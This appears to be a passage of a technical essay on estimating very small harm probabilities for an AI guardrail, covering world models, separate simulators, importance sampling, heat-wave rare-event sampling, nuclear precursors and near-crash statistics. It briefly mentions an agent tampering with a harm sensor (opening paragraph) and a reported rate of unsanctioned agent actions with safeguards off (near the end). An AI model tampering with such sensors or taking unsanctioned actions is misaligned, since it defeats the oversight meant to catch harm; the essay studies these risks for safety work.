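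Some theories make the same predictions about all the data, so their relative weights never change. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* gives the example of one theory that predicts when harm has happened and another that predicts when a sensor has recorded harm. As long as the sensor works, no observation can favour either theory. If someone tampers with it, the records fit the second theory better, so learning from them shifts weight away from the first, which tracks actual harm. A sufficiently cautious guardrail would keep both theories in its plausible set. It could then block the first attempt at tampering, provided that the first theory counts tampering as harm.

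The engineers are in a better position, because the power-cut theory also makes predictions about events other than explosions. The 2026 paper requires every future event to share its causal mechanism with some past event, so that what the system learned about one applies to the other. Old records of power cuts could tell the engineers how often the supply fails, and a test could show whether the valves close without it. Either would help settle their disagreement far more than another 100,000 uneventful actions. But they would think to look only because the theory is already on their list. If nobody had thought of the power cut, it would have no weight in the average, and they couldn't tell from the average that anything was missing.

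## Can a separately built simulator check the estimate?

A second simulator, built by another team from the plant's wiring diagrams and the physics of pressure vessels, might reveal the power cut even if the engineers had never thought of it. Its histories don't depend on what the world model contains, so they can contradict the world model in ways that more runs of the world model can't. How much the engineers learn depends on how they combine the two. They can replay the world model's catastrophes in the second simulator, or they can use the world model only to choose where to look and take the dynamics and probabilities from the second simulator.

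### Replaying the catastrophes

To replay a catastrophe, engineers take a history in which the world model predicts harm and set the second simulator to the same starting state. They give it the same action and disturbances, such as a stuck valve, and check whether the harm still occurs.

Replaying the explosions in a second simulator works well on the glitch that made a tank burst at normal pressure, which caused 999 of every 1,000 explosions in the world model. If the second simulator calculates the stress in the tank wall, the tank holds in those 999 replays and explodes only in the one where three valves failed. A replay is also less likely than a human inspector to reject a real danger because it looks absurd. If Castle Bravo's designers had calculated a 15-megaton yield and taken it for a bug, a second calculation that included the lithium-7 reaction could have supported the forecast.

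A world model that predicts camera images doesn't give the pressure inside a pipe, so engineers who replay a predicted explosion in a second simulator have to fill in the missing values that it needs. If the explosion doesn't recur, they may have guessed those values badly, or the second simulator may be wrong. They should try several values and find out why the two models disagree before they dismiss the prediction.

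The larger problem is that replays can't reveal a mechanism missing from the world model, even when the second simulator contains it. The engineers replay only histories from the world model, none of which includes a power cut. If the second simulator generates power cuts at random with a probability of one in a million, 1,000 replays have a 0.1% chance of including one. After the engineers discard the false explosions, they are left with an estimate of one in a billion, whereas running the second simulator by itself would give about one in a million.

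A better check would run the second simulator on some of the histories that the world model rates as safe. There are about a billion of those for every explosion from the three valves, so the check would need a method for choosing which ones to run.

### Rechecking the close calls

One use of the separate simulator is to recheck the histories that came close to failure. *Evaluation of failure probability via surrogate models* (Li and Xiu, 2010) develops this idea for a model that imitates another but needs less computation. Both models calculate a safety margin, such as the bursting pressure minus the actual pressure, and a negative margin means failure.

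They first showed why the fast model's answer isn't enough, however small its errors are. Suppose the true margin is exactly zero in every case, which just counts as safe, and the fast model puts it at −0.001. The fast model then gives a failure probability of 1 when the correct answer is 0. An error of one millionth would give the same result. The example is contrived, because real systems seldom have a margin of exactly zero, but it shows that a tiny error in the margin can cause the largest possible error in the probability.

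Their method uses the cheap model's answer when its margin is far from zero and runs the expensive model when the margin is within a threshold $\gamma$ of zero. They prove that the resulting failure probability is within $\varepsilon$ of the expensive model's if

$$\gamma > \frac{\lVert g-g_N\rVert_p}{\varepsilon^{1/p}},$$

where $g$ is the true margin, $g_N$ the cheap model's margin, and the numerator a measure of the average difference between them. With $p=2$ this is the root-mean-square error.

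The requirement is hard to meet when the probability is tiny. If the fast model's root-mean-square error is 0.01 bar and $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion, $\gamma$ is about 316 bar, so the engineers would have to recheck practically every run. Li and Xiu note that the formula gives an upper bound and that a much smaller threshold may be enough. But they say people rarely know the fast model's error, which makes the threshold hard to set. *Integration of local and global surrogates for failure probability estimation*, a 2026 paper, still lists this difficulty as a notable drawback.

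The error is especially hard to measure when the world model is missing a mechanism. Suppose the model is wrong by 100 bar during a power cut, and a power cut happens in one case in a million. Its root-mean-square error then rises from 0.01 to about 0.1 bar. A test set of a few thousand cases would almost certainly not include a power cut, so the engineers would set the threshold too low. During a power cut, the model would show a comfortable margin, so nobody would recheck it.

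Li and Xiu also offer a version without a threshold. It sorts the samples by how close the fast model's margin is to zero, reruns them in the slow model 100 at a time, starting with the closest, and stops when a batch leaves the estimate unchanged. In a test problem with a failure probability of about 0.0036, their most accurate fast models needed only 200 or 300 slow runs to match the result of a million slow runs exactly. With a less accurate fast model, the method stopped after 1,000 slow runs because the last 100 hadn't changed the estimate, which was still off by 0.0025, about 70% of the correct value.

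### Using the world model only to propose

A different method takes no answers from the cheap model at all. Peherstorfer, Cui and colleagues introduced it in 2016 in *Multifidelity importance sampling*, where "multifidelity" means combining models that differ in accuracy and cost. *Entropy-based adaptive design for contour finding and estimating reliability* (2021) sets out the steps:

1. Run the cheap model on a large number of inputs and collect the ones that lead to failure.
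2. Fit a distribution $q$ to those inputs, usually a mixture of several bell curves.
3. Draw a smaller number of new inputs from $q$ and run the trusted model on each.
4. Weight each failure in the trusted model to correct for having drawn from $q$.

The estimate is

$$\hat{\mu}_S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p_S(z_i)}{q(z_i)}\,\mathbf{1}_S(z_i).$$

Here $z_i$ stands for the inputs to the $i$-th run, including any random disturbances, and $p_S(z_i)$ is their probability under the trusted simulator. The last factor is 1 if the trusted simulator's run ends in harm and 0 otherwise. This is the ordinary importance sampling formula, with the trusted simulator supplying everything except $q$.

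To see why a poor world model doesn't bias the result, take the average over all the inputs that $q$ might produce:

$$\sum_z q(z)\,\frac{p_S(z)}{q(z)}\,\mathbf{1}_S(z)=\sum_z p_S(z)\,\mathbf{1}_S(z)=\mu_S.$$

The $q$ cancels, leaving the second simulator's own harm probability, $\mu_S$. If the world model suggests a false catastrophe, the second simulator's run ends safely and adds nothing to the estimate. If the world model makes a real route to harm look a hundred times too common, the weights correct for it. Peherstorfer and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased without assuming that the model used to build $q$ is accurate. Chaudhuri and Willcox (2026) write in a review, *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods*, that errors in that model affect the method's efficiency. A bad $q$ makes the weights vary more, so the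 engineers need more runs of the second simulator for the same precision.

The cancellation works only where $q$ is above zero, so the estimate still leaves out any failures that $q$ can never produce.

A very small $q$ is nearly as bad. Suppose the second simulator includes the power cut, which makes its harm probability about one in a million. The world model's explosions all involve three separate valve failures, so the engineers raise each valve's failure probability to one half and leave the power cut's at one in a million. In 800 runs, they have a 99.9% chance of seeing no power cut, in which case their estimate will be about one in a billion, with a reported error of around 9%. In the remaining 0.1% of cases, the estimate averages about 0.00125, which is more than a thousand times too high. These rare overestimates offset the usual underestimates, so the method is still correct on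 average.

They can avoid missing the power cut by reserving some runs for a search that ignores the world model. For example, they could draw a fifth of the 800 runs from a distribution in which one run in ten has a power cut. They would then expect 16 power cuts, each with a weight of about 0.00005, which together would bring the estimate to about one in a million.

They can do this without suspecting power cuts, by going through the list of faults that the second simulator can represent and making each one common in some of the runs. The number of combinations limits how far this can go. With 100 possible faults, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three, so it may be feasible to search all single faults and pairs but not every set of three.

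Another way of combining the models shows where the information comes from. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) splits the trusted model's failure probability into two parts:

$$\mu_S=\mu_M+(\mu_S-\mu_M).$$

Runs of the world model take little compute, so enough of them can make the estimate of $\mu_M$ very precise. The correction in brackets requires running the second simulator on the same inputs and recording where the two models disagree. In the plant, $\mu_M$ is one in a billion and the correction is about one in a million, so nearly all of the answer comes from the correction, which runs of the world model alone can't provide.

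### Heat waves in a simulated climate

*AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather* (Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on heat waves. The researchers used a learned model first to estimate the probabilities and then only to steer the search. They trained the model, an emulator, on 100 years of output from PlaSim, a physics-based climate simulator, to predict PlaSim's atmosphere six hours ahead, and ran it repeatedly to get longer forecasts. The event they studied was a very high average temperature over France or the US Midwest in the first week of August.

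The researchers chose PlaSim because it is simple and needs little enough computing power to run 50,000 times, which gave them a reference to check against. "Otherwise there is no way to know whether we have made a garbage prediction," Lancelin told Physics World.

Their method, AI+RES, is a form of splitting (RES stands for rare event sampling):

1. Start 400 PlaSim simulations on July 2 from the same state, with tiny differences in surface pressure, and let them drift apart until July 22.
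2. From each one, run 100 emulator forecasts to the first week of August, and average the temperatures they predict for that week.
3. Copy the simulations with high averages and drop those with low ones, with some randomness. Change the surface pressure of each slightly so that copies don't stay identical.
4. Continue the simulations in PlaSim, and repeat the selection on July 27 and August 1.
5. Count the heat waves in PlaSim at the end, giving less weight to simulations that the selection favored.

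The emulator's temperatures affect which simulations continue, but the final count does not include them. The researchers compared the results with several alternatives. A return period here is the average number of simulated summers between heat waves of a given severity.

| Method | Simulated summers | Return periods |
|---|---|---|
| PlaSim, run directly | 50,000 | The reference |
| PlaSim, run directly | 400 | Accurate up to about 50 years |
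| Emulator, run directly | 50,000 | Wrong even for events a few decades apart |
| Splitting steered by the current temperature | 400 | Levels off after about 100 years, as if heat waves could get no worse |
| Extreme-value curve fitted to direct PlaSim runs | 400 | Range includes the reference, but is up to four times as wide as that of AI+RES near 10,000 years |
| AI+RES | 400 | Matches the reference up to 50,000 years |

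The emulator could produce heat waves much more extreme than any in its training data, but it got their frequency wrong. For France, its curve happened to cross the correct one at a return period of about 2,000 years, so anyone who had checked only that point would have concluded that the emulator was accurate.

The same emulator worked well as a guide because the selection needs only a rough idea of which simulations are heading for extreme heat. Lancelin and colleagues also replaced it with forecasts from PlaSim itself, which are nearly perfect for this purpose. The estimates then varied less between repetitions and still agreed with the reference. This matches the theory, in which a better guide improves only the precision of the estimates.

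For events with a return period of 10,000 years, AI+RES was more than 100 times as efficient as running PlaSim directly, except in France, where the gain in precision peaked at a factor of 25 for 2,500-year events and fell to 10 for the rarest ones. The researchers attribute the fall mostly to chance, because they had only ten repetitions to measure the variation. They think the method did worse in France than in the Midwest because the emulator leaves out soil moisture, which PlaSim simulates. The emulator's forecasts of rare heat ten days ahead were noticeably worse for France. If the researchers are right, the mechanism missing from the emulator made the estimate less precise without making it wrong.

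The speed-ups also leave out the time spent running the emulator, which was about ten times faster than PlaSim on the researchers' hardware. Each simulation needed 100 forecasts at each of three selections, so at that rate the forecasts would have taken roughly ten times as long as the PlaSim runs they guided, and most of the speed-up would disappear. This matters less for the slower climate models that the method is meant for, because an emulator can be thousands of times faster than they are.

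The return periods also depend on the starting conditions. Every simulation for a region started from the same day in the same summer, and for France the researchers picked the start that had led to the hottest early August in the 100 years of training data. A "10,000-year" heat wave would therefore happen once in 10,000 repetitions of that summer. Lancelin and colleagues say that starting the simulations earlier in spring would remove this dependence.

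### What tested physics adds

AI+RES estimates the probability of a heat wave in PlaSim, and Lancelin and colleagues state that their work doesn't address how faithfully PlaSim's rare events represent the real world. The circularity argument therefore applies to PlaSim too.

A separately built simulator can be a worthwhile check, because people may have much better evidence for it than for the world model. Laboratories have loaded metal until it breaks, so an engineer can calculate whether a tank wall would hold at pressures her plant has never reached. A network that learned only from the plant's ordinary records would be extrapolating at those pressures. Similarly, the laws of fluid motion are the same on a mild day as in a heat wave, so testing a physics-based weather simulator on ordinary weather also checks part of what its heat-wave forecasts rely on.

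A physics-based simulator relies on simplifications as well as tested laws. PlaSim divides the world into cells about 2.8 degrees wide and treats the soil as a bucket that holds a limited amount of water. Its sea temperatures repeat the same cycle every year, so any heat wave that needs an unusually warm sea is missing from all 50,000 reference runs. The study, which *Physical Review Letters* published in August 2026, also left out climate change, according to the University of Chicago. A better climate model could easily remove some of these simplifications, but running it 50,000 times would take too much computing time. Researchers would therefore have to trust the method based on the theory and its success with PlaSim.

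Physical laws also don't determine how often the causes of an accident occur. They can establish what happens to the plant when the power fails, but the probability of a power cut comes from records or somebody's judgement. If that probability is ten times too low, so is the estimate, however good the physics is.

Using the world model only as a guide can cause the estimate to miss real dangers. Because the world model learned from data and the second simulator's builders worked from a list, the world model may capture a danger that the simulator lacks. When the world model proposes a history involving that danger, the second simulator's run ends safely, and the history adds nothing to the estimated probability of harm. Engineers should therefore keep the proposals that cause no harm in the second simulator and review the most probable ones, as they would with replays. The second simulator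 could also leave out the power cut if its builders worked from the same incomplete list of hazards.

### Harms that depend on people

Many of the harms that a guardrail would have to judge depend on what people do, and no simulator of people rests on laws as well tested as those for pressure or heat. Engineers can sometimes simulate the physical part of such a harm separately. Suppose an AI system's answer might help someone sabotage the chemical plant. A simulator might show that a certain kind of sabotage causes an explosion 20% of the time. If the probability that the answer leads to such an attempt is somewhere between one in a billion and one in a million, the harm probability is between 0.2 and 200 in a billion. A threshold of one in a billion falls inside that range, and a more exact figure than 20% wouldn't settle whether the harm probability is above or below it.

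Sabotage also undermines the weights. The calculation for the plant gives three simultaneous valve failures a probability of one in a billion because it treats them as a coincidence. A saboteur who knows that the three valves matter would disable them on purpose. Like an adaptive sampler, she would search for inputs that cause a disaster, and the probability of those inputs would depend more on her skill and intentions than on how often valves fail.

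For a harm with no physical part, such as a chatbot that gradually makes its users' mental health worse, the second simulator would have to be either a set of assumed rules about human behavior or another language model playing the users. Replays could still help find false catastrophes. For example, replaying a simulated bank run with proper accounts would show whether depositors had withdrawn more money than they had. Importance sampling would still give an unbiased estimate, but only of the harm probability under the assumed rules. If the modeler assumed that one depositor in 1,000 panics after a false rumor and the real figure is one in 20, the simulation can't correct the error. Correcting it takes observations of what depositors did after past rumors, most of which didn't end in a bank run.

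## What can real data short of a catastrophe establish?

A rumor that frightens some depositors and then dies out is a precursor, meaning an observable event that can lead to a catastrophe but happens more often than the catastrophe does. Precursors work well with splitting because people can often count the real events that correspond to its first few stages.

Suppose a world model estimates the probability that a driverless car's trip across a junction ends in a death. Splitting divides the way there into four stages, and engineers compare them with a record of 100,000 real crossings:

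| Stage | Model's probability of reaching it from the stage before | Real crossings that reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Less than two seconds from a collision | 0.01 | 1,040 |
| Less than half a second from a collision | 0.01 | 31 |
| The vehicles touch | 0.01 | 0 |
| Someone dies | 0.001 | 0 |

The model's four probabilities multiply to one in a billion. The record supports the first, since the model predicts 1,000 crossings at that stage and the record has 1,040, a difference that chance alone often produces. The second is about three times too low. It implies that about 10 of the 1,040 crossings should have come within half a second of a collision, but 31 did. If the second probability were right, the chance of seeing 31 or more would be less than one in a million.

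The evidence about the third stage is much weaker. If each of the 31 closest calls had a 9% chance of ending in contact, there would still be a 5% chance that none did, so the real probability could be nine times the model's estimate. The record provides no evidence about the last stage.

The engineers can replace the second probability with the measured 3%, which raises the estimate to about three in a billion. They should also trust the last two probabilities less, because they come from the same model. If both are also three times too low, the estimate rises to about 28 in a billion.

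What if the engineers set the model aside and use only the record? The last probability could then be as high as 1, and the upper limit on the probability of a death is

$$\frac{1{,}040}{100{,}000}\times\frac{31}{1{,}040}\times\frac{3}{31}\times 1=\frac{3}{100{,}000}.$$

The precursor counts cancel, so the rule of three gives the same upper limit for 100,000 crossings without a death, even if the stages are ignored. That limit is still 30,000 times the model's original estimate. Precursors can therefore show that a model is wrong, as they did at the second stage, but they don't lower the limit on the real probability.

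Lowering the limit takes separate evidence about a later stage. Crash laboratories, for example, produce collisions on purpose. If 3,000 laboratory collisions caused no fatal injury, and they were representative of collisions at junctions, the last probability, that a collision is fatal, would be below about 0.001, and the limit would fall to about three in 100 million. For most catastrophes, nobody can safely produce the next-to-last stage 3,000 times. The alternative is to wait, but at the corrected rates the engineers would need about three million crossings to expect ten contacts, and about three billion to expect ten deaths.

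### Near-accidents at nuclear plants

The best-known attempt to estimate a catastrophe's frequency from precursors concerns American nuclear reactors. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 calculated the risk of severe accidents with event trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a loss of outside power, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. In 1978, a committee that reviewed the study recommended analyzing real incidents the same way. Six months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island suffered severe core damage.

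Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, screened about 19,400 incident reports from 1969 to 1979. They examined 529 in detail, classed 169 as precursors and considered 52 of those significant. For incidents that had set off a dangerous sequence, they calculated the probability that the remaining safety systems would have failed too. If a plant had only found a safety system broken, they calculated how many emergencies to expect while it was out of action and how likely the backups were to fail in one.

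In simplified form, the estimate of the accident frequency is

$$\hat{\lambda}\approx\frac{1}{T}\sum_i c_i,$$

where $c_i$ is the probability that precursor $i$ would have led to severe core damage and $T$ is the number of years that all the reactors together had operated. An actual accident counts as 1. With one accident and ten precursors of 0.1 each in 500 reactor-years, for example, the estimate would be 2/500, or 0.004 per reactor-year.

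Minarick and Kukielka estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, and about half of that estimate came from Three Mile Island. A rough calculation in the report's preface, based on only one such accident having happened, suggested that the estimate could be two or three times too low or 10 to 100 times too high.

Many of the precursor study's rates for single failures and initiating events were within a factor of 10 of those used in the 1975 study's event trees. That is a loose standard when an accident takes several failures, because three rates that are each ten times too low make the product a thousand times too low. The preface warned that a casual reader might find the precursor estimate of core damage frequency incompatible with the 1975 study and similar assessments, but said the difference was quite likely within the statistical uncertainty.

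In *Interim Research Information Letter 136 for the Accident Sequence Precursor Program*, Minogue (1983), who directed research at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, put the average of the risk assessments published by then at about 3 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years. The precursor estimate was 6 to 15 times as high.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, replied that the precursor estimate was thirty times too high. Dividing by thirty gives 6 to 15 accidents per 100,000 reactor-years, which is lower than even the average risk assessment. According to Minogue, the institute argued that the event trees didn't reflect the plants' actual equipment, that operators deserved more credit for improvising, and that some of the failures were irrelevant. The incident reports can't settle these objections because they are about what would have happened next.

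Two of the institute's other choices are harder to defend as corrections to an estimate for the 1970s. It counted years of operation into 1982 without adding the precursors from 1979 to 1982, which lowers the estimate regardless of how many occurred. It also allowed for the expected benefit of improvements made after Three Mile Island, which matter for future risk but can't have made the earlier reactors safer. After the reviews, the original team reduced its range by about a quarter, to between 1.3 and 3.5 per 1,000.

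Minogue considered the precursor results and the risk assessments "not inconsistent", but only after excluding Three Mile Island and the two most serious near-accidents, on the assumption that plants had fixed the causes. He also explained that the accident frequency was the least reliable number in the study because frequency estimates rely more on extrapolation and less on observation the further along an event tree a failure lies. The junction example has the same problem at its third and fourth stages.

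Science Applications, which employed Minarick and Kukielka, had another of its teams review their work. Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983), in *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497*, recommended treating the frequency as a semi-quantitative indicator of the industry's past performance and not using it to predict the future. Plants change their equipment and training in response to incidents, so the failure rates from one period may not apply to the next.

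The study was better at finding dangerous sequences than at estimating their frequency. In 1978, the Rancho Seco reactor in California lost its non-nuclear instrumentation and cooled too quickly. Minogue wrote that this was arguably a new class of accident, which risk assessments had not covered. Once the incident had revealed the mechanism, engineers could act on it without knowing its probability.

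### Extending a curve from near-crashes

Engineers can use how close each near-crash came to a collision, as well as the number of near-crashes. If near-crashes become rarer at a steady rate as the gap shrinks, the trend suggests how often the gap reaches zero. Engineers can extend the trend with a curve from extreme value theory, which Huang and Lam used to extend recorded data.

Bai, Lam and Engelke (2022), in *Rare-Event Simulation Without Variance Reduction*, set out the standard method, known as peaks over threshold. Let $Y$ be the severity of an event, $u$ a high threshold that some of the data exceed, and $a$ the severity at which the catastrophe happens. Then

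$$P(Y\ge a)\approx P(Y>u)\left(1+\xi\,\frac{a-u}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The data give $P(Y>u)$ directly, as the share of cases above the threshold. The scale $\beta$ depends on how far those cases typically exceed it, and the shape $\xi$ on how quickly they become rarer as severity increases. The tail is heavy if $\xi$ is positive, and severity has an upper limit if $\xi$ is negative. When $\xi$ is zero, the bracketed factor becomes $e^{-(a-u)/\beta}$.

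Suppose 100 out of 10,000 crossings come within 1.5 seconds of a collision, and the fitted scale is 0.2 seconds. The curve then has to extend over the remaining 1.5 seconds, and the answer depends heavily on the shape:

| Shape $\xi$ | Estimated probability of a collision per crossing |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37 in a million |
| 0 | 5.5 in a million |
| −0.1 | About one in 100 million |
| −0.2 | Zero |

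With only 100 near-crashes, the standard error of $\xi$ is about 0.1, so the data can't reliably distinguish between neighboring rows.

Bai and colleagues tested the method on simulation output, where they knew the right answer. One test used the average of ten normally distributed numbers. They drew a million samples and fitted the curve to the top 0.1%. For an event with a probability of about one in a million, the estimates were close to correct on average, while more than 30% of the plain-sampling estimates were zero. For an event with a probability of 1.3 in 10 billion, half of the 1,000 estimates were more than 70 times too low, and the highest was about 300 times too high. They conclude that the method may be unsuitable when the event lies too far beyond the threshold.

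These tests were favorable in one respect, because a single mechanism produced both the mild and the severe values. The theorem behind the formula requires the distribution's tail to settle into a regular shape. Most textbook distributions meet this requirement, but Bai and colleagues point out that nobody can verify the assumption in practice. For near-crashes, the assumption means that collisions must be more extreme versions of the same events.

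Suppose nearly all near-crashes happen because a driver brakes late, and the curve with a shape of −0.1 describes them perfectly. Suppose also that the brakes fail in one crossing in a million, and that this always causes a collision. The curve gives a collision probability of about one in 100 million, which is roughly 100 times too low. There is a 99% chance that none of the 10,000 crossings includes a brake failure, so the fit would look excellent. The theorem still holds, because nearly all the cases above a high enough threshold would be brake failures, but the engineers would have no data above that threshold to fit.

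### Comparing simulated and real near-misses

Near-misses are also common enough to compare between a simulator and the road. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose a criterion for this called Risk Estimation Fidelity. A simulator meets it if

$$\Pr\left(|\hat{\theta}_s-\hat{\theta}_r|\le\varepsilon\right)\ge 1-\alpha.$$

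Here $\hat{\theta}_r$ is the failure probability per scenario estimated from real tests, $\hat{\theta}_s$ is the one estimated from simulated tests, $\varepsilon$ is the difference that the testers will tolerate, and $1-\alpha$ is the confidence they require. A "failure" can be any event they choose, such as a near-miss. The difference between the two estimates has three parts:

$$\hat{\theta}_s-\hat{\theta}_r=(\hat{\theta}_s-\theta_s)+(\theta_s-\theta_r)+(\theta_r-\hat{\theta}_r).$$

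As in the circularity argument, more simulation shrinks only the first part and doesn't change the second, which is the simulator's own error. More real tests shrink the third part.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the procedure with made-up numbers. A car has 17 near-misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The testers want 95% confidence that the two rates differ by no more than two percentage points, but they get only 83%. Doubling the number of simulated scenarios raises this to 91%. They then improve the simulator, which now produces 58 near-misses in 2,000 scenarios and passes.

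The simulator adds little in the last step of the example. The testers run 50,000 more simulated scenarios and get a near-miss rate between 2.7% and 3.0%. Adding the tolerated error of two percentage points on each side gives a range of 0.7% to 5.0% for the real rate, with 90% confidence. The 500 real scenarios alone give a narrower range, about 1.8% to 5.0%, with 95% confidence. A smaller tolerance would make the simulator more useful, but certifying the simulator to that tolerance would take more real tests.

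Meeting the criterion can't show that a simulator is reliable for catastrophes. If neither the real tests nor the simulated ones contain a catastrophe, both estimates are zero and agree perfectly, so even a simulator in which the catastrophe is impossible would pass. Zhao and colleagues leave out cases where failures are this rare. They also note that matching estimates can come from quite different failures, and that a hazard missing from the simulation is much worse than a false alarm, although the criterion treats both errors alike.

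Some counts of possible first stages now exist for AI agents. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs with safeguards switched off, a rate of about 8% (95% confidence interval roughly 4% to 15%). A world model that gave unsanctioned actions a probability of 1% under these conditions would be clearly wrong. A model that gave 8% would have passed a test of its first stage, but to reach a harm probability of one in a billion, the probabilities of its later stages would have to multiply to about 12 in a billion. Ten cases are too few to test that, because even if none of them had reached the next stage, that stage's probability could still be as high as about 26%.

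The 8% also isn't a rate for ordinary use. Zhao and colleagues distinguish between testing scenarios as they come up in operation and testing ones that people have selected. In the second case, the overall probability is

$$\theta=\sum_i \theta_i\,w_i,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the failure probability in scenarios of type $i$ and $w_i$ is the share of real use that they make up. If situations like those in the institute's tests make up one in 10,000 uses, they contribute about 8 in a million to the first-stage probability. If they make up one in ten, they contribute about 8 in 1,000. Either figure would apply only to systems running without their safeguards.

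### Tests for world-model simulators

A world model that gives the right overall rate of near-misses may still be wrong about what a particular action leads to. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is likely. A driving world model learns from recordings of human drivers. When engineers use it to test another driver, it has to predict the results of actions that people rarely took, and those predictions are based on little data. A guardrail would have the same problem whenever an AI system proposed something unusual.

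Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence that a world model should reach in order before anyone accepts its verdicts on safety:

| Level | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The generated world looks plausible | Scores for visual quality |
| L1 | The world responds to actions | Different commands lead to different results |
| L2 | Predictions hold within stated conditions and up to a stated time | Comparison with real behavior, and a detector that refuses unfamiliar cases |
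| L3 | People can tell the simulator's failures from the driver's | Known signs of failure, checked against real failure data |
| L4 | Good results in simulation predict good results in reality | A measured correlation between the two |

L0, L1 and the time limit in L2 were measured for Vista, the driving model whose cars often left their assigned path in the dashcam test, and for a newer driving model, Epona. Each model received 400 clips with a commanded maneuver, and a separate program judged which maneuver the generated video showed.

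Vista scored better for visual quality, but Epona followed commands better. The maneuver matched the command in 54% of Epona's videos and 33% of Vista's, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Epona's average distance from the commanded path stayed within half a lane's width for 3.2 seconds, and Vista's for 1.6 seconds. Some of this error comes from the judging program, which was off by an average of 0.77 meters even on real footage. The result shows that a better-looking model may be worse at predicting what an action does, though two models are too few to establish a general rule.

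The lower levels would catch many bad models. The top level, "verdict-transfer-validated", helps less with harm probabilities than its name suggests. A simulator that makes every kind of crash ten times too rare can still rank drivers perfectly, so its results would correlate well with reality. For catastrophes, there are no real outcomes to correlate the results with. Catastrophes are also likely to happen outside the conditions the training data cover, where the proposal rules out relying on the model.

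The L2 detector may also fail to detect a missing mechanism. In the chemical plant, the moment before the power cut looks like any other moment, so nothing would make the detector refuse the case. Oefinger and colleagues say that general methods for setting the L2 limits don't exist yet, and that the real failure data for L3 are scarce. They also haven't shown that the five levels are sufficient or in the right order.

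### Testing the parts

Engineers who can't test a whole system to destruction can often test its parts. They then need to know how the errors in their models of the parts combine. Reeb, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of Composite Systems by Discrepancy Propagation*, calculate an upper bound on the whole system's failure probability without any measurements of the whole system. Their method goes through the parts in order:

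1. Run the simulation and record the signals that pass between the parts.
2. Measure how much the simulated inputs to the first part differ from the real ones.
3. Take the real test cases for that part and reweight them in the least favorable way. The reweighted inputs may differ from the simulated inputs by no more than the measured amount, and the outputs should differ from the simulated outputs as much as possible.
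4. Use that output difference as the limit on the next part's inputs, and repeat.
5. Find the largest failure probability that is compatible with the limit on the final output.

The third step solves the problem

$$B_{\text{out}}=\max_{w}\,D\left(p_w^{\text{out}},q^{\text{out}}\right)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D\left(p_w^{\text{in}},q^{\text{in}}\right)\le B_{\text{in}},$$

where $D$ measures the difference between two distributions, $q$ is the simulated distribution, $p_w$ is the distribution of real test cases with weights $w$, and $B_{\text{in}}$ and $B_{\text{out}}$ are the limits on the differences.

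Reeb and colleagues prove that the final bound is valid under certain conditions, most importantly that the test cases for each part cover every input the part will receive in operation. If a part behaves randomly, the engineers also need to know the whole distribution of its outputs for each test input.

The researchers tried the method on eight standard problems, each adjusted to have a real failure probability of 1%. When the simulated inputs differed from the real ones, the usual 95% confidence bound from simulation alone was too low in 67.5% of runs. The method's bound was never too low in that setting, and it was too low in only 2 of the 160 runs across all settings. However, its bounds were often very loose. The averages ranged from about 1% to 93%, depending on the problem and the quality of the simulation, and many were between 10% and 40%.

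Engineers can still use a bound of 20% on a real probability of 1% to avoid trusting a bad simulation, but the method can't easily produce a bound near one in a billion. An estimate of $D$ from $n$ samples has an error of around $1/\sqrt{n}$, and moving one outcome in a billion into the failure region changes $D$ by about one in a billion. Detecting that change would take on the order of $10^{18}$ samples, compared with the three billion trials that the rule of three requires. In practice, the amount of computation limits the method to about 1,000 test cases per part. Reeb and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are larger than safety-critical uses normally allow. They suggest using the bounds as a check before expensive real-world tests, or when only one part of an existing system changes.

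Estimating smaller probabilities requires assumptions about how the parts behave in untested conditions. In *Validating predictions of unobserved quantities*, Oliver and colleagues (2015) discuss when such extrapolation is reasonable. They argue that a model's agreement with observations shows, by itself, only that the model can predict those quantities in those conditions. They propose representing each known source of error inside the model, testing that representation against data, and then checking whether the tests covered what the new prediction depends on. This is much easier for a physics model of a pressure vessel than for a neural network, which doesn't separate well-tested laws from guesses.

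### Catastrophes without precursors

Some catastrophes skip the intermediate stages. Engineers at the chemical plant might measure progress toward an explosion by the number of failed valves. In 100,000 actions, the model predicts about 300 cases with one failed valve and probably none with two. The real record would probably look the same, because a power cut takes the plant directly from no failed valves to three, and there is a 90% chance that no power cut happens in that time. The data would then support the model at every stage the engineers could check, even though the model leaves out power cuts.

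Testing the valves separately wouldn't reveal the problem if the test bench always had power. Reeb and colleagues' conditions exclude this case because they require the tests to cover every input a part receives, including electricity, but the engineers have to know that electricity is an input. The method also assumes that the simulation connects the parts as the real system does. If the simulation leaves out the shared power supply, the bound isn't guaranteed to hold for the real plant.

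The best clue that failures share a hidden cause is that they occur together more often than chance would predict. If the valves failed independently, the chance of two failing together five or more times in 100,000 actions would be less than one in 10,000. If the engineers see that many joint failures, they should look for a shared cause, even though no explosion has happened. Minogue's list of nuclear precursors includes a real case from May 1974, when three auxiliary feedwater pumps at the Turkey Point plant in Florida failed to start during a test. If each pump had independently failed once in 100 attempts, all three would have failed together only once in a million.

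Minogue thought the predictions of the risk assessments of the time differed from the precursor estimates mainly because the assessments couldn't model common-cause failures and subtle interactions. He also noted that the assessments could predict the general type of accident at Three Mile Island, but did not model well the operators' mistaken actions that made it worse. A test of the equipment alone would not have included those actions.

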